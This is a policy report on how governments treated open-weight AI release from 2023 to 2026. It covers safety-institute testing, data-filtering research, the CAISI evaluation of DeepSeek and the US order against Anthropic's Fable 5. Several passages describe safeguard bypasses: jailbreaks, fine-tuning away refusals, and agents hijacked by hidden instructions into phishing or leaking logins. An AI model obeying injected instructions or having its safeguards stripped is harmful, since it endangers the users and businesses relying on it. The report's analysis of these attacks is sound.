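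In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. AISI and its American counterpart then jointly tested two closed models before release, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

| Joint test | What the institutes examined | Report published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, strength of safeguards | 19 November 2024, four weeks after release |
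| OpenAI's o1 | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development | 18 December 2024, about two weeks after release |

The testers could usually get around the safeguards on Claude with publicly known methods. In the American cyber tests, o1 solved cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. The institutes had limited time and described the results as preliminary. The tests show that two companies had begun to share unreleased models, but they do not establish whether every company at Bletchley had kept its promise.

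### Structured access for the state

This arrangement is structured access with a government as the user. The developer decides what AISI may see and on what terms, much as OpenAI decided what customers could do with GPT-3, although AISI may get deeper access than any customer. The public's access does not depend on AISI, so a company can share a model with it and publish the weights the next day, whatever the tests find.

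| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AISI needs the developer's agreement | AISI needs the developer's agreement |
| Testing after release | AISI needs the developer's help to go beyond the public service | AISI can download and modify the model |
| AISI finds a danger before release | The developer can delay, add safeguards or narrow access | The developer can delay or withhold the weights |
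| AISI finds a danger after release | The developer can fix or withdraw the model | The developer can warn users, but the copies remain |

Early access therefore matters most for open models, although AISI can study them more freely later. The type of access also matters because, as AISI notes, auditors who can only send prompts and read answers cannot assess what people might do by modifying an open-weight model. That assessment requires the weights or an equivalent way to change the model.

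A staged release, like that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, can give AISI time to test a foreign open model before its weights are public, but British law did not require Moonshot to wait for the results.

### The Seoul commitments

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed. The signatories included Meta, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, all of which publish weights. Four more companies joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

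Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds for severe risks, assess its models against them before release, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which left them free to publish weights when they chose.

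The promise not to deploy comes closer to limiting release than anything else in these British-backed agreements. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promise. Its effect also depends heavily on how each company words it. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had listed and Meta could not make it safe. If a model would give significant help towards one, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

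The word "uniquely" makes Meta's highest threshold a test of marginal risk. A model that could guide an attack might stay below the threshold if another available model could guide the same attack. Meta's lower threshold for release should cover some of these cases, but Meta would decide what counted as significant help.

### The international scientific report

Countries at Bletchley also agreed to produce a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat. The review summarises research without recommending policies, so it neither supports nor opposes a ban on publishing weights.

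The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, reported broad agreement that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, though experts could still disagree about how dangerous a given model was. The report credited open weights with helping research and widening access, but warned that developers cannot recall them and that flaws can persist in products built on them. It said it was unclear whether open release would make the AI market more or less concentrated.

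The February 2026 edition again recognised the benefits of open models, especially for people and organisations with few resources. Its summary focused on why misuse of these models is harder to prevent or trace, and gave the same reasons that British officials had listed in October 2023. But developers had published much stronger models since then.

### Safer weights through data filtering

Officials had also suggested in 2023 that developers look for and remove training data that could give a model dangerous abilities. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues), published in August 2025. It is the experiment on biological hazards that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites.

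The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents likely to help with biological weapons. The researchers searched for suspicious terms to find those documents. The stricter filter removed every document the search flagged. The milder one used an AI model to choose which flagged documents to remove, so that more ordinary biology stayed in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

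On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their other abilities did not noticeably decline. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by methods applied after training.

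That is much better than a refusal that 100 examples can remove, but the weights could still be misused. The fine-tuning text was only about 1/1,800 the length of the original training text. By the usual formula, the attack takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and renting that much compute should cost tens of dollars. An attacker could easily afford to fine-tune on more text, though finding enough relevant text might be difficult.

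Filtering also failed to stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker could connect a filtered model to a search tool and let it read the missing documents. The researchers recommended combining filtering with other defences. Their result may not hold for larger models, because the models they tested were small and Casper and colleagues later reported that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

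A safeguard that still works after a model is downloaded is especially useful to a government that doesn't want to restrict release. Britain has helped to develop one but has not required anyone to use it.

### No frontier AI law by late 2026

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. Ministers then delayed legislation several times.

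The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a narrow offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The offence would cover an open image model fine-tuned for this purpose, but not a general image model that was merely capable of producing such images. The EU's 2026 ban goes further because it can also apply to general systems whose providers failed to take reasonable precautions.

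The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, a developer in London can publish the weights of a new general-purpose model without showing it to AISI, although the EU's rules apply if people in the EU can download it.

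## US policy from 2025: promoting open weights, restricting the strongest closed models

Under President Trump, the US government first set out to promote open weights. In June 2026, it also began deciding who could use the strongest American closed models. By August 2026, the White House was asking companies to submit closed models for testing but exempting open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

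### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest closed models. DeepSeek estimated that computing for the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

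According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, DeepSeek's R1 reopened the American debate on open weights. It weakened the case for restricting American weights, because people could now get capable ones from China. But it also worried officials who thought Chinese laboratories were catching up by studying what Americans published.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after R1 appeared, ordered a review of Biden's policies, made "global AI dominance" an aim of the United States, and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. The order does not mention open weights. The government received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which proposed more than 90 federal actions and included a passage headed "Encourage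 Open-Source and Open-Weight AI".

The White House encouraged open models, arguing that start-ups could build on them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments could use them with data too sensitive to send to another company, and that academics needed weights and training data for rigorous experiments. NTIA had listed much the same benefits a year earlier. The Action Plan added that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, so America needed leading ones "founded on American values".

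In 2024, NTIA considered both the chance to spread American technology and the danger of helping rivals. The Action Plan's passage on open models mentions only the first. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

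The White House left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and proposed five supporting measures:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without signing long contracts
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, then a pilot scheme
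- build a permanent organisation to run that scheme
- write a new federal plan for AI research
- have NTIA bring businesses and others together to help small and medium-sized firms adopt open models

Only the measure for NTIA specifically concerned open models. The others mostly made it cheaper to train or study any kind of model, and none paid companies to publish their weights. These measures were modest given how valuable the White House considered open models. However, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, noted that NTIA's favourable 2024 report had much less power to set the agenda than the White House policy. Companies deciding whether to publish their weights now knew that the president's staff wanted them to.

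The Action Plan contains nothing like NTIA's proposal to set danger thresholds and keep restrictions in reserve. It addresses biological weapons mainly by requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. In NTIA's grid of responses, this would count as restricting materials instead of models. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, was to test leading American models for national security risks and to examine Chinese ones for security flaws and political bias.

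### OpenAI publishes weights again

On 5 August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their licence allows commercial use and modification, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. After R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He had delayed the release twice during the summer, the second time saying that OpenAI needed more safety tests because it could not take weights back once they were out.

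OpenAI's researchers tried to find out what a skilled, well-funded attacker could do with the larger model. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then to perform as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks. They compared this altered version with existing open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. The altered version generally did worse than o3 and did not reach "High" in either field. It did slightly better than the open models on some biological tests, but OpenAI judged that publishing the model would not substantially advance what open models could do. Outside experts reviewed the method.

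This was one of the most thorough assessments any developer had made before publishing weights. OpenAI tested the model as users could modify it, with its safeguards removed, and compared the danger with both a fixed level and the alternatives already available. The fixed level guards against the gradual build-up of risk that NTIA's test could miss. But OpenAI chose the level, carried out the attack and made the decision itself. It also could not test training methods that nobody had yet invented, which an attacker can apply to the same weights years later.

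OpenAI published the weights of a model that it considered safe even after hostile fine-tuning, but offered ChatGPT agent, which it had rated "High" in biology, only through an interface.

### CAISI tests DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). The tests covered 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own servers rather than testing DeepSeek's app.

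| Test | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Harmful requests, using a common jailbreak | The updated R1 complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |
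| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading ones |

In a hijacking, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulations sent phishing messages, ran malicious software and gave away login details. This matters to any business that lets a model handle its email, whether or not anyone intends to misuse the model.

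The jailbreak figures are relevant to a company offering a public chatbot, since users might get it to produce something harmful. They are less informative about open weights, because a determined attacker can fine-tune an open model from any country to stop refusing requests. Users can remove political bias in the same way. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

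Critics objected more to the report's framing than to its measurements. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, complained that the report presented DeepSeek's weights as a security threat although it had found no hidden code or secret transfer of data. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The cost comparison was also narrow, since the price per task on a paid service is a poor guide to what it costs a company to run a free model on its own machines.

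By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The evaluation gave prospective users reasons to choose an American model, but it came months after DeepSeek released the weights. It did not assess whether releasing them had made attacks more likely.

### Mythos and the June order

The government turned its attention to closed models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic kept the weights private and gave only selected partners access, so that they could strengthen their defences first, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains. In a later test that Anthropic described to Axios, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*,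 2026).

This was structured access under the company's own rules. White House officials wanted to take part in such decisions but disagreed about how far to go. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

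The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to protect government computer systems against AI-assisted attacks and to design a voluntary review of new models. It differs from Biden's 2023 order on almost every point relevant to model release.

| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
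| Which models | Interim threshold of 10^26 operations | Models the National Security Agency selects using classified cyber tests |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Whether companies must take part | Yes | No |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Approval needed before release | No | No |

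Testing a model's abilities avoids the weakness of compute thresholds, but the tests are secret. A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the public cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

Under the order, companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes this as a review before public release, but the order ends the 30 days when the partners get access, and the public may have to wait longer.

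That sequence suits a closed model, which a company can give to the government, then to banks and hospitals, and then to everyone. It could also suit an open model if the developer offered partners a hosted version before publishing the weights. The order does not exclude open models, but its review includes no steps specific to them, such as having testers fine-tune a model as an attacker would.

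The order also says the review creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join or if 30 days proved too short.

### The order against Fable 5

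On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions, with different limits on what users could do with each. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters, called classifiers, that blocked requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both versions. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

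The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The Commerce Department did not specify the danger in its letter, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

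In its defence, Anthropic argued that Fable 5 posed little marginal risk. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in further tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. If the tests were sound, the order stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for things they could do more easily with other models.

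A company trying to get its product back on sale ran those tests, and the government published no evidence of its own. Even so, officials' later conduct suggests they thought the problem could be fixed. InfoQ (2026) quoted Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would correct the safety issue and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official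 tests.

It also proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attack would take, and how easily others could learn the method. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first. An agreed scale would help, because officials had responded to a minor bypass as they might to a disastrous one.

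The episode also showed the control a company keeps over a closed model. The company could stop all use of the model within hours of an order, and it had a new safeguard running for every user within about two weeks. A company can do neither once it has published a model's weights. The same control let the government take a product away from reportedly hundreds of millions of people without publicly explaining why.

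### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department issued this order under export law, although no one had shipped anything. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something that previously didn't require one. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military uses it had in mind.

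For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Texas, the law can treat this as sending the technology to Brazil. But the rule requires a "release" of the technology, and Fable 5 users type questions and read answers without ever seeing the weights or the code.

Past rules support Anthropic's position on this point. In 2016, the department decided that being able to access technology is not a release unless the access reveals the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

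The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights by training its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that object code can also be reverse engineered, though laboriously, and the law does not count object code as a release. Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That theory would fit an answer about missile guidance, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

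The administration had also made its position harder by abandoning Biden's export rule, which would have given it a specific control on closed weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on it.

Export law does not cover published technology, so the department could use it against a model offered through a website but not, under the existing rules, against weights that anyone can download. This gives a company a perverse incentive to publish its weights if officials become suspicious of its model. Few companies would do so, because they would lose the income from selling access, but a developer that already planned to release its weights would face less legal risk.

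### GPT-5.6 and licensing by request

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed the government what the models could do, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and gave the government the partners' names. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partner organisations, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving customers one by one.

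OpenAI had classed the strongest version, Sol, below its "Critical" cyber level. In the company's tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government control should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from people who defend computer systems. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

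The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market. The think tank, which usually supports Democrats, accepts that there may have been good reasons to act on Mythos. It objects to secret rules under one person's control, which a president could use to favour friendly companies. It wants Congress to let officials restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review, and to apply the same protections to open-weight models.

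On the day of the June order, WilmerHale had written, accurately, that the text let developers decide when to release their models and gave the government no veto. The order against Fable 5 came ten days later under different legal authority, so it did not strictly break the promise about licensing, which covered only the voluntary review. But it changed what companies could safely assume about the consequences of saying no. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the June events, though two cases in one month don't establish how the government would treat every later model.

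Neither company objected to government review as such. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies were asking the administration to write down a standard procedure instead of deciding case by case.

### The August framework and its exemption

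The administration finished the procedure in early August and presented it to AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish the text. Public information about how the procedure applies to open models comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and the first accounts seemed to disagree.

Ramkumar (2026) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that open models made by American companies were exempt from government review (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Bloomberg reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, published in The Straits Times). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in Politico that the review did not apply to open models and drew no distinction between countries (*White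 House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

These accounts are compatible. Ramkumar's sources said that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Such a rule would exclude American open models because they are open, and Chinese open models because they are both open and Chinese. Most likely, then, all open-weight models are exempt, and each newsroom put a different part of the exemption in its headline. Nobody outside the process can confirm this without the framework's text.

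The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models it covers as unclear. Even companies at the White House meeting could be unsure whether the framework applied to them. Ramkumar reported that "state-of-the-art" could mean different things to officials and developers, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

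The exemption changes little in practice for Chinese models. The US government cannot make Moonshot hand over a model before release, and Moonshot would have few reasons to join a voluntary American programme. CAISI can test the weights once they are public. The exemption has more effect on American companies, because it means the government does not ask to see a strong open model from Nvidia or OpenAI before it is published.

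The exemption is easiest to defend while open models remain clearly weaker. CAISI and AISI had found Kimi K3 well behind the latest closed models in cyber ability, so a review of the most dangerous models would not have included it anyway. If that was the reason for the exemption, a threshold based on ability would have been enough. It would have excluded weak models of both kinds and covered open ones once they became strong enough. The administration gave up that safeguard by exempting open models as a category, even though AISI's estimate of the lag suggested that they might match Mythos Preview within months.

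### Kimi K3 and the dispute over Chinese weights

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the treatment of Chinese models a political question. The model was good enough to make investors doubt both America's lead and its companies' spending on data centres. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, and of improperly distilling American models. The government has not made clear how many of these chips it thinks Moonshot has. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

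Both accusations are about how Moonshot built the model. If true, they could justify penalties against the company, but they do not make the weights more dangerous to users. The distillation accusation does matter for access to closed models, because a provider that sells answers to anyone may be helping a competitor train an open model that is not subject to the strict controls the provider's own customers face.

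Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open weights. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds rather than all of them. A selective ban would leave harmless models available and cause less disruption for the American firms that use them. It could stop American cloud companies from offering a banned model and American businesses from building on it, but it would do much less to stop a criminal from using a private copy. A ban would therefore address concerns about dependence on Chinese suppliers, or about agents that are easy to hijack, better than concerns about deliberate misuse.

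Technology companies opposed restrictions in an open letter, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models help AI develop and make it more secure. Many of the letter's backers also had a financial interest in the outcome. Google and Microsoft sell access to open models through their cloud services, Google publishes its own Gemma models, and several backers wanted to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

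Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead called for compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. He also suggested that Chinese models violated American rules, a concern that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shared. Reviewing both kinds of model follows from the premise behind the June order. If a model's hacking ability is dangerous enough to justify testing when Anthropic controls every user's access, it is at least as dangerous when no one controls access. Enforcement would be weaker for Chinese models, because Congress could compel American developers to submit their models but could reach Chinese ones only through the American companies that host or use them.

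Amodei's proposal would also help his company, Anthropic, which loses customers to cheaper Chinese models. The *New York Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict those models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter opposing such restrictions. Nearly every participant's public position matched its commercial interests, though that does not make the arguments wrong.

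Restrictions on American closed models could make Chinese open ones more attractive. In The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said many companies were already prepared to switch to Chinese open weights if the government took further action. A business that has lost access to a model overnight has good reason to want one it can keep on its own computers, even if it is six to ten months behind. The government would then have less control over what that business used, and the Chinese developer would also have little control because it had published the weights.

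The administration had not settled on a response by the autumn. At a conference in Las Vegas in August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the government wanted to support American open-source AI and that compulsory regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Bessent proposed an independent regulator, similar to the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which AI companies would have a significant say. The White House also published a 24-page strategy in August naming 15 critical technologies. According to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), the strategy does not mention open weights, although the Action Plan had called open models geostrategically valuable 13 months before. A separate plan for AI was still due.

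## Why governments left open release largely free

No measure that took effect in Washington, Brussels or London required a developer to get official approval before publishing a general-purpose model's weights. The table compares these measures with two that companies never had to follow, California's vetoed bill and the abandoned export rule.

| Instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Duties on closed models | Duties on open models | Who gets controlled access |
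|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Binding; revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Report training, security and test results | The same | No provision |
| US Commerce report, 2024 | Advice | Danger thresholds, still to be written | Audits | Monitoring, some testing before release | Researchers (proposed) |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol; no unreasonably risky release | The same, but shutdown only of copies the developer controls | No provision |
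| US export rule, January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025 | 10^26 operations, or more if open models improved | Licence to export weights | None | Approved holders abroad |
| EU AI Act | Binding | General-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation; safety duties for the strongest | Less documentation; the same safety duties for the strongest | The AI Office, on demand |
| UK frontier policy | Voluntary | Agreement with the company | Testing before release | The same | AISI |
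| US Action Plan, 2025 | Policy statement | None | Testing by CAISI | Encouragement to publish | CAISI |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Binding; withdrawn after 18 days | Officials' decision about one company | No access for foreigners | None | A group of American organisations |
| US review scheme, 2026 | Voluntary | Secret cyber tests | Up to 30 days' government access | Reportedly exempt | Government and trusted partners |

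No instrument in the table imposes heavier duties on open models than on closed ones, although the irreversibility argument would support doing so. Several impose lighter duties on open models. Only SB 1047 would have expressly forbidden some releases, and only the EU has a binding law in force that places safety duties on developers of the strongest open models. The American measures also shifted within three years from reporting on all large models to reviewing only closed ones.

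### Too little evidence of added harm

The Commerce Department's NTIA gave as its reason that models were changing too quickly for it to conclude whether open weights brought more marginal risk than benefit. Six months later the department's export bureau made a similar judgement. In Britain, a House of Lords committee had already called a complete ban disproportionate.

Even the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, among the groups most worried about the risks, told NTIA that it was not yet asking for export controls on these models, only for the government to have such controls ready. Some of the research officials were waiting for had not been done. The center said that the few small studies had not tested large models trained deliberately on material such as virology papers, and that it knew of no published evaluation of how much a design tool like Evo would help someone develop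 a biological weapon.

The EU and California are harder to explain this way. Legislators in both places treated high training compute as a warning sign and approved duties for developers of the strongest models, without proof that publishing weights had made anyone less safe.

Good evidence of harm didn't lead to limits on release either. NTIA was most certain about the harm from AI-generated sexual images, but it didn't recommend restricting the weights of image models. Later British and EU measures against such images targeted particular tools rather than open weights in general.

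American officials also needed much less evidence to restrict a closed model. They acted against Fable 5 after a report of one bypass. Lack of evidence explains the Commerce report well but explains American policy two years later poorly.

### The difficulty of enforcement

A country that bans open weights while others allow them has to stop its citizens from downloading them from abroad. NTIA pointed out that this would mean restricting access to websites, and could split the internet between countries with open models and countries without them.

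Enforcement also becomes harder as training gets cheaper. In its notes, NTIA quotes a rule of thumb from the former chief executive of Mosaic, a company that trained AI models, that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to a quarter each year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in three years:

$100 million × (1/4)^3 ≈ $1.6 million

If that many more organisations could train such a model, the agency warned, rules covering all of them could become impossible to enforce.

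But in 2024 the problem was still manageable. NTIA thought many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and few companies anywhere could afford to build the next generation. A rule that bound Meta and a few other companies would have delayed the release of the world's best open weights, at least for a while.

Some control is possible even after release. People usually run very large models in commercial data centres, so NTIA expected a model's size to affect how well takedown requests work. GitHub told NTIA that files posted online are obscure by default, and that a model becomes widely available largely because platforms help people find it. Takedowns and reduced visibility would not stop a determined attacker with a private copy, but they would make casual misuse harder.

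The difficulty of enforcement better explains why the US government didn't restrict Kimi K3 in 2026 than why it didn't restrict Llama in 2024. That difficulty is also a reason to act before release, while the developer still has the only copy, so it doesn't by itself favour leaving developers free to publish.

### Legal limits on restricting publication

American officials had reason to expect a lawsuit if they restricted model weights. NTIA listed the free-speech objection among the drawbacks of restriction and said any restriction would need constitutional analysis first. Among the commenters, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had argued that American courts treat source code as expressive and that a similar argument could protect the sharing of weights. G. S. Hans, a law professor, had written that companies might use the reasoning of the Bernstein encryption case to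 challenge export restrictions.

The threat may have made officials more cautious, but it did not stop California's legislature from passing SB 1047, and Governor Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. The threat mattered less to Biden's 2023 order than the law he was using, which let him demand information but not forbid publication.

The First Amendment was probably at most a supporting reason why the United States left developers free to publish model weights, since the EU and Britain, where it does not apply, also left them free. EU legislators could have written a stricter law. The British Parliament could have passed a frontier AI bill, but ministers never introduced one.

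### Pressure from companies and researchers

Supporters of openness organised internationally early on. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, collected 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models, and didn't ask for any particular law.

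Many of the signatories had no obvious commercial interest, such as the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Those with an obvious commercial interest included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, and three people from Mistral AI, among them its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and its adviser Cédric O. Two serving ministers, Audrey Tang of Taiwan and Jean-Noël Barrot of France, also signed.

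Barrot's signature shows that a French minister and Mistral's leaders were on the same side in the month when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, but it doesn't show who had persuaded whom. The statement also came too late to affect Biden's order. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), posted on 7 November, described the order and the summit as events of the previous week.

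Influence is better documented for the Commerce consultation. On 25 March 2024, two days before comments were due, Mozilla (2024) publicised a letter in which it, the Center for Democracy & Technology and others asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" in considering whether to regulate the publication of open models. NTIA lists the letter in its notes and says it based its findings "in large part" on what it heard from the public.

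The influence is clearest in the agency's method. NTIA quoted a comment from Bommasani and colleagues asking it to consider marginal risk, and adopted their definition almost exactly, including the example of search engines. Several signatories of Mozilla's statement, including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, also helped write the marginal-risk framework that Kapoor and colleagues published during the consultation. Researchers who favoured openness, some at organisations that publish models, therefore helped choose the test, though they did not determine its result, since evidence of a large added risk would have counted against their position.

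Mozilla also hosts the undated *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. The economists ask governments and companies to promote open-source AI rather than restrict it, and compare today's worries with politicians' early fears about encryption.

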